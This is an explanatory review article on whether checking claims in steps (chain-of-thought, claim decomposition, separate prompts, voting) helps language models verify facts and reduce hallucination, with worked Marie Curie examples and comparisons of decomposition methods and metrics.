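# Chain-of-thought decomposition for claim verification: does checking in steps reduce hallucination?

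## Claims, verdicts, hallucination and reasoning in steps

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether evidence supports a statement. Fact-checkers at news organisations do it by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do it too, and many of the statements they check were written by other language models. A model can judge a claim against the evidence in one step, or it can split the claim, check each part and combine the results. Many researchers have hoped that working in steps would reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce statements that nothing supports. Whether it does is hard to settle because "reduces hallucination" can refer to several different measurements.

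Verification comes near the end of the fact-checking process. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and sorts the work into four tasks: finding claims worth checking, looking for earlier fact-checks of them, retrieving evidence, and verifying the claims against that evidence.

The verifying step can be written as a function. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, give it as

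M : C × D → {0, 1}

where C is the set of claims, D is the set of documents, 1 stands for "supported" and 0 for "not supported". The label is the verdict. A verifier that reasons before it answers has two outputs:

R : C × D → T × {0, 1}

Here T is the set of reasoning traces, where a trace is the text the model writes before giving the label. The definition does not require the trace and the label to agree. A model can reason soundly and then output the wrong label, or reach the right label through a false statement.

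### What the labels mean

The claim "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" can be checked against this passage: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, one in physics in 1903 and one in chemistry in 1911." The birthplace and the number of prizes are right, but the field is right for only one of the prizes.

With two labels, the claim is unsupported. *VERISCORE* (2024), which presents a method for scoring long model-written texts, uses a typical definition. A claim is supported if the search results support everything in it and contradict nothing in it, and otherwise it is unsupported. Two labels are simple to score, but they treat different failures the same way. "Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics", which the passage contradicts, and "Curie enjoyed cycling", which it doesn't address, both get a 0. Rao and colleagues accept this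 because outright contradictions are rare in the kind of data they work with.

The three labels usually used to separate these two cases come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning, and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor data set that adds evidence from tables, states the rule for claims with several parts. Supporting such a claim requires evidence for every piece of information in it, but refuting it requires evidence against only one. The Curie claim is therefore refuted, however strong the evidence for the part about Warsaw.

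The border between "refuted" and "not enough info" is partly a matter of convention. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info", since a person can hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues considered that verdict unnatural and instead told annotators to ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the answer is yes, the claim is refuted. In the Curie example, the words "two Nobel Prizes" prevent a similar dispute. If the passage only listed the 1903 and 1911 prizes, a strict annotator could object that she might have won a second physics prize.

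Finer scales exist for claims that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 4,568 real claims examined by 50 fact-checking organisations, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking (claims that are technically true but mislead by what they omit). The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six ratings, which *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, the last for inaccurate statements that are also ridiculous. For compound statements, PolitiFact's editors look at the individual pieces and then rate the overall accuracy. Unlike in FEVEROUS, one false piece need not make the whole statement false. An editor could probably defend either Half True or Mostly False for the Curie claim.

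Labels with the same name can also have different criteria. The prompt in *AfrIFact* (2026), which covers fact-checking in African languages, defines "Support" as accurate with "nothing significant missing", almost word for word PolitiFact's definition of True. An omission can disqualify a claim from "Support" under this wording, but not under VeriScore's.

People do not fully agree on verdicts either. Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and measured a Fleiss kappa of 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, using a related statistic on 100 real-world claims, got 0.62. Some apparent model errors on such data reflect disagreement among the people who labeled it.

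### Hallucination, and three ways to reduce it

A hallucination is a statement by a model that neither its source nor the facts support. The Curie claim is a hallucination if a model wrote it and an ordinary mistake if a person did, but the verification task is the same either way. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) describes detecting hallucinations as an entailment problem, which means asking whether the generated sentence must be true if the source text is true. Detecting hallucinations is therefore claim verification with the source as evidence.

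Usage varies, though, which affects what gets counted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from it but may still be true. As models began answering questions without any source text, many researchers began to use the word for any factual error. Surveys, including *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), now commonly separate faithfulness (agreement with the input) from factuality (agreement with the world).

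Suppose a model summarises the Curie passage and adds that she died in 1934. This is true, but the passage does not mention her death. A researcher studying summaries would call the sentence an extrinsic hallucination, while one studying factual accuracy would call it correct. A verifier that has only the passage should mark the sentence unsupported, which describes its relation to the passage and does not imply that it is false.

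Liu and colleagues try to unify the usages by making the standard of truth explicit. An evaluator specifies a reference world W (a document, a database or facts about the world in general) and a policy P for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim c in the output is true, false or unknown relative to W and P, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. On this definition an unknown claim is not a hallucination, although a two-label verifier would reject it. Two studies can therefore check the same texts and correctly report different hallucination rates.

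The same paper raises the question of what has gone down when an advertised technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". For stepwise checking there are three plausible answers, and experiments often test only one.

The most common is detection, meaning whether a checker catches more unsupported statements when it works in steps than when it checks in one go. Detection is scored only on the labels, so a checker that rejects the Curie claim gets full credit whatever it wrote beforehand.

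But the checker is also a language model, so it matters whether working in steps reduces hallucination in its own reasoning. For example, it could correctly reject the Curie claim but give the made-up reason that she "was born in Paris". Vykopal and colleagues warn that models can produce plausible explanations that do not reflect the evidence. These errors matter to anyone who reads the explanation, but the detection score does not measure them. Longer reasoning also leaves more room for false statements, so detection could improve while hallucination in the reasoning gets worse.

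The final question is whether the text a reader receives after the check contains fewer errors. Changing "two Nobel Prizes in physics" to "Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" repairs the Curie sentence. Deleting the sentence also removes the error, but it removes a correct birthplace and a correct number of prizes too. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether their method lowered the rate of hallucinated content without lowering the amount of correct content. Even when the check catches an error, the model that rewrites the sentence may introduce a new one, such as a wrong date, while correcting the prize field.

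### Three ways to take steps

Chain-of-thought is the general name for intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When the model picks the steps itself, the result is a free chain. The best-known way to get one is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A much more elaborate prompt can also leave the chain free. The prompt in *Veri-R1* (2025) sets an output format, defines three labels and requires the model to cite its evidence by number, but its only instruction about the reasoning itself is to verify the claim step by step. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer, produce a free chain without being prompted to, so a baseline prompt with no instructions about reasoning still tests reasoning in these models.

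On the Curie claim, a free chain might note that the passage gives Warsaw as the birthplace, which matches the claim, and that both mention two Nobel Prizes, then conclude that the claim is supported. Every statement before the conclusion is true, but the model never compared the prizes' fields. Another run might go straight to the chemistry prize and reach the right verdict in one line.

A guided chain also fits in a single response, but the prompt lays down the steps. Eliav and colleagues instruct the model to split the claim into sub-claims, look in the source for a passage that supports or contradicts each one (this is attribution), label each one, and then derive a verdict on the whole by a fixed aggregation rule. For the Curie claim the response would contain something like this:

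| Sub-claim | Evidence found in the passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | "born in Warsaw in 1867" | supported |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | "She won two Nobel Prizes" | supported |
| Both prizes were in physics. | "one in chemistry in 1911" | refuted |

The claim fails because one part of it fails. Giving the field its own row makes it harder to skip, but this only helps if the model splits the claim this way. If the model had written "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes" as its second and last sub-claim, the split would have removed the error before any checking began.

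In both kinds of chain, the model has the whole claim and everything it has written so far in its context at every step. With separate prompts, each step or question goes to the model in its own call, with only the context the designer selects. One version sends each sub-claim to a verifier with the evidence. Another turns the claim into questions. For the Curie claim, one call would contain "Where was Marie Curie born?" and another "In which fields did Marie Curie win Nobel Prizes?", and neither would contain the claim itself. In a further call, the model compares the answers, "Warsaw" and "physics and chemistry", with the original sentence and finds the mismatch.

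Dhuliawala and colleagues built their method, Chain-of-Verification, on questions of this kind. The model drafts a text, plans questions about the draft, answers them and writes a revised version. Among the variants they tried, the "joint" one uses a single prompt for both the questions and the answers, with the draft in view. The "factored" one gives each question its own prompt without the draft, so that the model cannot copy a mistake from it. Only the factored variant fully counts as separate prompts, so results for Chain-of-Verification need to be labelled with the variant used. The model also had no documents and answered from what it had learned in training, so it may make the same mistake about Curie in both the draft and the check.

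Separate prompts require more model calls. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small, cheap verifier, calculates the number for a set of model-written biographies. Each biography has 110–150 words and contains 26 to 41 individual facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography.

### Scoring a checker

The plainest score is accuracy, the share of claims that get the right label. It misleads when most claims share a label. Suppose a checker examines 100 claims, of which 10 are unsupported, with these results:

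| | Checker flags it as unsupported | Checker passes it as supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsupported | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Really supported | 12 | 78 | 90 |

Its accuracy is (8 + 78) / 100, or 86%. A program that labeled every claim "supported" would have 90% accuracy but catch none of the unsupported claims.

Recall for the unsupported class is the share of unsupported claims that the checker caught, here 8 of 10 (80%). Precision is the share of its flags that were right, here 8 of 20 (40%), so most of the flags were false alarms. Both numbers depend on the class being measured. For the supported class, recall is 78 of 90 (87%) and precision is 78 of 80 (98%), so a precision figure is hard to interpret unless the paper names the class.

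Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls on each class. With two classes the formula, which both *MiniCheck* and Rao and colleagues use, is

BAcc = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

TP and TN count the claims in each class that the checker labelled correctly, and FN and FP count those it got wrong. The checker above scores ½ × (80% + 87%), or about 83%. The program that always answers "supported" has a recall of 100% on one class and 0% on the other, so it scores 50%, the chance level.

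The 10% in this example is realistic. In LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the *MiniCheck* team compiled from ten data sets, the share of unsupported test claims ranges from 10% in one set of news summaries to 77% in a set of reasoning steps that models wrote while answering questions. Among claims made by people, refuted claims can be the majority. They make up 62% of the AVeriTeC test set, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute to journalists' tendency to pick false or misleading claims to check. Always answering "refuted" would be 62% accurate on that set, even with four labels to choose from.

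When a class is small, a handful of claims can change balanced accuracy a lot. In the table, catching one more unsupported claim raises it by five points. Balanced accuracy can also stay high despite many false alarms when supported claims are plentiful, as the gap between 83% balanced accuracy and 40% precision shows.

Macro F1 takes precision into account as well as recall. The F1 score of a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high. It is 0.53 for the unsupported claims in the table and 0.92 for the supported ones. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.73, so the small class counts as much as the large one. The program that always answers "supported" gets 0.47. FEVEROUS has three labels, and only about 5% of its claims are "not enough info". A verifier that never used that label could reach 95% accuracy,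 but the equal weighting would keep its macro F1 from rising above 0.67.

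## Why smaller sub-tasks might suit a language model better

The case for having models check claims in parts rests on several independent assumptions. The first is that models make more mistakes when an input holds more facts. The second is that writing out steps gives a model more computation before it gives a verdict. The third is that searching for one narrow fact finds better evidence than searching for a whole claim. The fourth is that when a check fails, someone can see which part failed. The fifth is that a person or a weaker model can oversee small steps more easily than a long argument. Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from arithmetic, puzzles and question answering, which differ from claim verification in important ways.

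### Writing out the steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested prompts containing a few worked examples, usually eight, each with its reasoning written out before the answer. These prompts more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On single-step problems, accuracy rose very little or fell. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

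A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so a longer response means more computation. Wei and colleagues tested whether this alone explained the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. They had models print a row of dots before answering, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed near the baseline, as it did when the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. The extra computation helped only when the model used it to write something relevant before answering.

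Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory of why relevant steps help. They treat a question as a choice among N possible answers and argue that the error grows in proportion to N^(2/d), where d is the effective number of dimensions in the model's representation of the input. A chain replaces the one large choice with n smaller ones, which have m₁, …, mₙ options and multiply to N. Up to a shared constant,

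direct error = m₁^(2/d) × … × mₙ^(2/d)

chain error ≤ m₁^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

When d = 2, choosing among 64 answers at once gives an error of 64 units, while three choices among four options give at most 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. With only four possible answers, two choices between two options give 2 + 2 = 4, the same as answering directly. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2). If each step has far fewer options than that, splitting the task further raises the error.

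Checking in steps could still help with claim verification, even though a verdict has only two to four possible labels. The simple version of the theory assumes that every chain leads to a different answer, but in verification many lines of reasoning end in "unsupported". Nadgir and colleagues do not apply their result to verdicts, and it isn't obvious how to count the options in one.

### Giving each sub-task its own prompt

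Later in 2022, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method with separate stages for splitting and solving. The model first splits a problem into easier ones, then solves them in order, with each answer available to the next. On SCAN, a test that involves translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Both prompts had the same examples of how to translate commands, and the chain-of-thought prompt lacked only the splitting stage, so the improvement came from the splitting.

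On GSM8K, the same method, this time in a single response, raised accuracy only from 60.87% to 62.39%. Accuracy rose by about six points on problems with five or more steps but fell by about two points on two-step problems.

In *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), each kind of sub-task gets its own prompt and examples. A search engine or an ordinary program can take over any sub-task that a language model does badly. In one comparison, the task was to pick out the letter at a given position in each word and join the letters. A single chain that spelled out the full procedure did worse than the same procedure spread over separate prompts. This is fairly direct evidence for separate prompts, though part of the advantage may come from the extra room they leave for examples of the hard sub-task.

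The advantage of smaller sub-tasks can disappear when a single chain already does well. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports 93.17% on GSM8K for a single chain and 92.34% for a method that plans sub-tasks and executes them over about five model calls, using roughly six times as many tokens.

### When a model can do the parts but not the whole

Splitting a task should help most when a model can handle every part but still fails at the whole. Press and colleagues documented this failure in GPT-3 models in 2022. They called it the compositionality gap, the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows all the component facts. A model might know that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, yet answer incorrectly when asked what year the book's author was born.

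Newer models still have the gap. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured it at 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model they tested and 39% for the largest. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. This fits the idea that written steps help, since o4-mini can write out the author's name before looking for a birth year, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

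In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on invented facts to find the mechanism. The networks failed when the second fact had never appeared in a two-step question during training. Their early layers found the intermediate answer, but their later layers had learned only to output retrieved facts and could not use the intermediate answer to look up the second fact. Training the network to pass its internal result through the same layers a second time largely fixed this. Writing "John Boyne" in the response probably has a similar effect, because the model can then read the name as ordinary input.

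Many compound claims don't have this structure, however. Marie Curie's birthplace and her prizes are separate facts, and neither is needed to look up the other. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting unrelated tasks into one prompt. They used only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone. Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 percentage points lower when the prompt contained ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

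The models reasoned less about each task when a prompt contained several. With k tasks, the reasoning per task shrank to roughly k^m of its length in isolation, with a median m of −0.54. At that rate, a task in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Tasks that need long reasoning then fail, while easier ones still get enough. Accuracy did not fall on one-word factual questions or on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that took the models little reasoning. Checking "born in Warsaw" against a short passage is probably closer to those easy tasks than to graduate physics. If so, checking simple facts together loses little accuracy, and separating them matters mainly when at least one is hard.

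There is also a formal reason to expect parts to be easier. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) considers tasks in which a wrong first step always makes the final result wrong, so the error rate on the first step cannot exceed the error rate on the whole task. Claim verification does not meet this condition, because a checker that wrongly rejects Curie's birthplace still gives the right verdict on the full claim, which is false for a different reason. High accuracy on whole claims is therefore weak evidence that a model judges their parts well.

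### Locating errors and overseeing small steps

Wei and colleagues said the chain could help find where reasoning went wrong, although they noted that it may not fully describe the model's computation. They read 50 chains that had led LaMDA, a Google model, to wrong answers. In 46% of them the mistake was minor, such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. Zhou and colleagues located errors more precisely in a task that involved joining the last letters of words. The model rarely picked the wrong letter, and most failures came from dropping or duplicating a letter when it joined them, so the joining step was the one to improve.

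Separate sub-tasks also make repairs easier, since a developer can replace one without touching the rest. Khot and colleagues added a step that repaired badly formatted answers to maths problems, and accuracy rose by 14 to 17 points even though the change had nothing to do with reasoning. So when a multi-step system beats a single prompt, the extra steps may only have made the answers easier to score.

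The oversight argument is older than chain-of-thought prompting and comes from AI safety research. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. A person splits the question into easier ones, copies of the current system answer them, and the combined answer becomes training data for the next version. Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The method assumes that many contributors can solve a hard problem together when each sees only a small piece of it. The research organisation Ought studied this assumption under the name factored cognition.

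*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme test of small steps so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. Each model call received the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system called the model repeatedly for each step until one answer led every other by three votes, and it discarded responses that were too long or badly formatted. Using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

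The voting does most of the work. Suppose a single call gives the right move with probability p and the same wrong move otherwise. With a required lead of k votes, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If p is 0.999, a million steps without voting would contain about a thousand errors. With k = 3, the chance of an error at each step falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Small steps make voting practical, because long answers rarely match word for word and so are hard to count as votes for the same thing.

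Meyerson and colleagues argue that such narrow steps would also be easier to audit, though they did not test this, and that smaller, less dangerous models could do most of the work. Auditing depends on checking being easier than producing, which is often true for people and computer programs but less reliably true for language models. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own solutions to number puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks. Its performance got worse in almost all of them, largely because it kept rejecting correct solutions. Performance improved substantially when a conventional program checked the solutions. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any system whose overseer often rejects correct work would have the same flaw.

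### Derivable steps and missing facts

In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy and the position of the disks determine the next move. Answers in arithmetic likewise follow from the problem statement. In one of Wei and colleagues' worked examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he now has 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. The answers to tasks involving SCAN commands, letters in words and shortest paths also follow from the model's input. Careful work in small steps can, in principle, get all of them right.

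A missing fact is different. The Curie passage doesn't give the year of her death, and reasoning about the passage can't supply it. The model has to recall the year from training or get it from another document. Otherwise it can only say that it doesn't know or make up an answer, and a prompt that requires an answer at every step gives it more chances to make one up.

Chains of thought sometimes help with factual questions because the steps bring together facts the model already has. Wei and colleagues asked PaLM whether sentences about sports were plausible, which is close to claim verification. In one of their examples, the sentence has João Moutinho catching a pass in an American football championship, and the chain includes the fact that he plays soccer. PaLM scored 95.4% on this task, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. The gain was minimal on CSQA, a set of common-sense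 questions.

Voting also cannot correct a fact that the model usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues' method requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives Curie's correct birthplace in 30% of calls and the same wrong city in the other 70%. By the formula above, requiring a lead of three votes, which removed almost every error from the puzzle, would here reduce the chance of a correct answer from 30% to about 7%.

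Retrieval is the obvious remedy, and a narrow question may make a better search query than a long claim. Khot and colleagues made search one of their sub-tasks and got better results than chain-of-thought on three sets of questions that required several facts. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) proposes a similar approach to claim verification, which gathers evidence for each sub-claim separately and uses what one check finds, such as a person's name, to make the next sub-claim more specific.

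How much better searching could help depends on why checkers fail. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) sorts the errors of a checker that made a single pass over the evidence:

| What went wrong | Small, selected store of evidence | Full store |
|---|---|---|
| The reference evidence was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| A later selection step dropped it | 2 | 3 |
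| The checker had all of it and still gave the wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the full store, narrower queries might have fixed the 28 cases where the search failed, and perhaps the 3 where selection failed. They could not have found the reference evidence in the 37 cases where the store lacked it. With the selected store, 56 of the 62 errors were failures to judge correctly evidence that the checker already had. Reasoning in steps has the best chance of helping with these errors, because the right verdict should be derivable from that evidence.

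### What splitting can break

A language model usually does the splitting, and it can do it badly. Zhou and colleagues found that their method could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed on once they wrote the split by hand. They also found that a prompt that teaches a model to split maths problems does not teach it to split questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The wording of a command in SCAN shows where to split it, which helps explain the near-perfect score on SCAN, but claims are less regular. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies found that the way a claim is split affects the result, and that splitting does not consistently improve it across input lengths and verifiers of different strength.

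Splitting a sentence can also strip meaning from its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into parts, the second of which is "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921." A verifier that sees only this part can't tell who "he" is, so a repair step has to put the name back. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that the parts follow from the original text, cover its content and keep their meaning when read alone.

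Even a split that meets these requirements may lose an implication. The claim "The senator voted for the bill after its sponsor donated to her campaign" might be split into three sub-claims: the sponsor donated, the senator voted for the bill, and the donation came first. All three could be true, but none implies that the money bought her vote, which is probably what a fact-checker would want to examine. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, raises this problem and adds that none of the work it covers gives a criterion for when splitting a claim is sure to preserve its truth.

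Finally, checks by the same model are not independent. A model that confuses Marie Curie with her daughter Irène Joliot-Curie, who was born in Paris and won one Nobel Prize, could get both the birthplace and the number of prizes wrong for the same reason. Separate prompts would not prevent this, because the confusion is in the model rather than the context.

Errors were mostly independent in the Towers of Hanoi. When gpt-4.1-mini ran the same 10,000 steps twice, it never failed the same step both times. Yet one step of the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Li and colleagues found a stronger pattern in their grouped tasks. Each model lost accuracy on largely the same tasks whatever the group size, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between different models averaged only 0.24. If claims behave similarly, a second model would catch more of the first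 model's errors than rerunning the first would, especially if the two had different training.

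## Splitting a claim into parts

After a split, the verifier usually sees only the parts, so it can catch an error in the original claim only if one of the parts still contains it. Two properties make a split of a claim C into parts c₁, …, cₙ faithful:

soundness: C ⊨ cᵢ for every part

completeness: c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ ⊨ C

Here X ⊨ Y means Y must be true whenever X is true. An unsound split adds something the claim does not state, so the verifier may reject a true claim because the addition is false. An incomplete split omits part of the claim, so the verifier may accept a false claim.

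The claim "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" shows how easily this happens:

| Split that loses the error | Split that keeps the error |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. (true) | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. (true) |
| Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. (true) | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. (true) |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics. (true) | Both prizes were in physics. (false) |

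With the left-hand split, a false claim passes even if the verifier makes no mistakes. The claim is that Curie won at least two Nobel Prizes in physics. The parts in the left-hand split are that she won at least two Nobel Prizes and that at least one was in physics, and both would be true of someone with one prize in physics and one in chemistry. The parts in the right-hand split are that she won at least two Nobel Prizes and that all of them were in physics, which together imply the claim.

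Strictly, the right-hand split is slightly unsound, because a person with two physics prizes and one chemistry prize would satisfy the original claim but not "both prizes were in physics". Keeping "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics" as a single part avoids both problems but makes the part larger. Superlatives carry the same risk as numbers. For example, splitting "the oldest bridge in Paris" into "a bridge in Paris" and "old" loses the comparison.

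### From text to parts

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the procedure into one prompt, so its method, DAD, is a convenient guide. Suppose a chatbot has written, "Marie Curie remains an inspiration. Born in Warsaw, she won two Nobel Prizes in physics."

The system first cuts the text into sentences. It sends them to the decomposer one at a time, each with the user's original question and up to two sentences on either side. This can lose relationships that cross a sentence boundary, such as a cause in one sentence and its effect in the next.

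The decomposer then selects the checkable content. It should discard the first sentence, because no evidence could settle whether someone is an inspiration, and keep the second. If a sentence mixes fact and opinion, the decomposer keeps only the factual part, so a later verdict of "supported" does not cover the opinion.

Next, it rewrites the sentence to stand alone: "Born in Warsaw, Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics." It may use only the question and the neighbouring sentences, and if they don't make clear who "she" is, it should report that instead of guessing. Many systems split first and rewrite the parts afterwards.

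Before splitting the claim, the model lists any relationships that the parts must preserve. The prompt's examples include cause, time, comparison and negation. None of them obviously covers the link between "two" and "in physics", so the model has to identify that link without a clear example to follow.

A careful system would finish by checking whether the parts together preserve the meaning of the original sentence. An ordinary verifier can do this by treating the parts as evidence and the original sentence as the claim. Given the left-hand Curie split, it should find that the parts do not support "two Nobel Prizes in physics", and the decomposer could then split the sentence again.

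DAD doesn't run such a test. *CREDENCE* runs three simpler tests, for compound sentences, missing names or numbers, and near-duplicates. Each part of the left-hand split makes a single statement, and the split keeps Curie, Warsaw and the number two, so it would pass at least the first two tests.

### What decomposers produce

The main designs differ in the form of their output. The examples here are illustrative:

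| Method | Output | What the Curie claim might become |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts, as small as possible | Curie was born in Warsaw. Curie won Nobel Prizes. Curie won two Nobel Prizes. Curie's Nobel Prizes were in physics. |
| WiCE | Sub-claims, usually fewer and larger | Curie was born in Warsaw. Curie won two Nobel Prizes in physics. |
| VeriScore | Only the parts that evidence could settle | The same as for WiCE, but without any opinions in the text |
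| Question-based methods | Questions | Where was Curie born? In which fields did she win Nobel Prizes? |
| FOLK | Logical predicates joined by "and" | Born(Curie, Warsaw) ∧ Won(Curie, two Nobel Prizes in physics) |
| ProgramFC | A short program | Look up the fields of Curie's prizes, store the answer, then test whether every field is physics. |

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, compared several splitting prompts on model-written biographies of 500 people. The FActScore prompt has the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", and the WiCE prompt has "Segment the following sentence into individual facts". The wording is similar, but counting only the parts that the original sentences supported, the FActScore prompt produced about 32 per biography and the WiCE prompt produced 20. The prompts' different worked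 examples probably account for most of this difference.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found the same order on other texts. VeriScore split single claims from Wikipedia into an average of 2.6 parts, WiCE into 3.1 and FActScore into 3.9. For the longer answers in FELM, a set of ChatGPT responses with human labels, the averages were 5.1, 5.4 and 8.7.

FActScore's small parts suit its original purpose of reporting the percentage of facts in a long text that a source supports. One missing fact among thirty hardly changes that percentage, but a missing fact can reverse the verdict on a single claim.

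Logical notation looks as if it should prevent omissions, but it doesn't. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced FOLK and give an example in which GPT-3.5 handles a claim about a competitor named Lubabalo Kondlo. According to the claim, he took silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, and the inauguration of these Games was in Beijing in July 2011. With the names shortened, the model's translation is

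Won(Kondlo, silver medal) ∧ Inaugurated(2012 Games, July 2011, Beijing)

A search dates the inauguration to December 2011, so the second predicate is false and the claim fails. However, the first predicate no longer mentions the 2012 Games, so a silver medal from any event would satisfy it. The model happened to restore this detail when it turned the predicate into a search question. Its verdict was correct, but its explanation included a hallucinated date for the inauguration, December 2012, which contradicts the search result.

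ProgramFC uses the language model only to write the program. Each step can use the answer to an earlier step, which helps when a claim refers to something indirectly, as in "the director of the film that won". In Wang and Shu's tests on HoVer, a data set of claims that require facts from several articles, ProgramFC had a higher macro F1 than FOLK on claims that needed two facts (71.0% against 66.3%), but a lower one on claims that needed four (52.9% against 60.4%). These differences are uncertain because the tests sampled only about 100 claims from each data set.

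In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) later ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Over nine data sets, FOLK averaged 80.0% balanced accuracy and ProgramFC averaged 77.3%. Self-Ask, which uses ordinary follow-up questions, averaged 80.2%, so the formal notation brought no advantage with this model.

### The trouble with adding context back

Putting a missing name or other context back into a part can change what the verifier is testing, as Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, show with a made-up biography of Quentin Tarantino. One sentence reads "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Only the decade is wrong, yet the score for the sentence depends heavily on how the system adds context:

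| Procedure | Resulting parts | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | Three statements about Tarantino, all of which now mention the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker. He was an influential director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 3 of 4 |

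Adding context after splitting a claim spreads the wrong decade to every part. If the context is added first, the description "an American filmmaker" becomes an extra fact to check. Because that fact is true and can reappear for every sentence about Tarantino, it inflates the biography's score.

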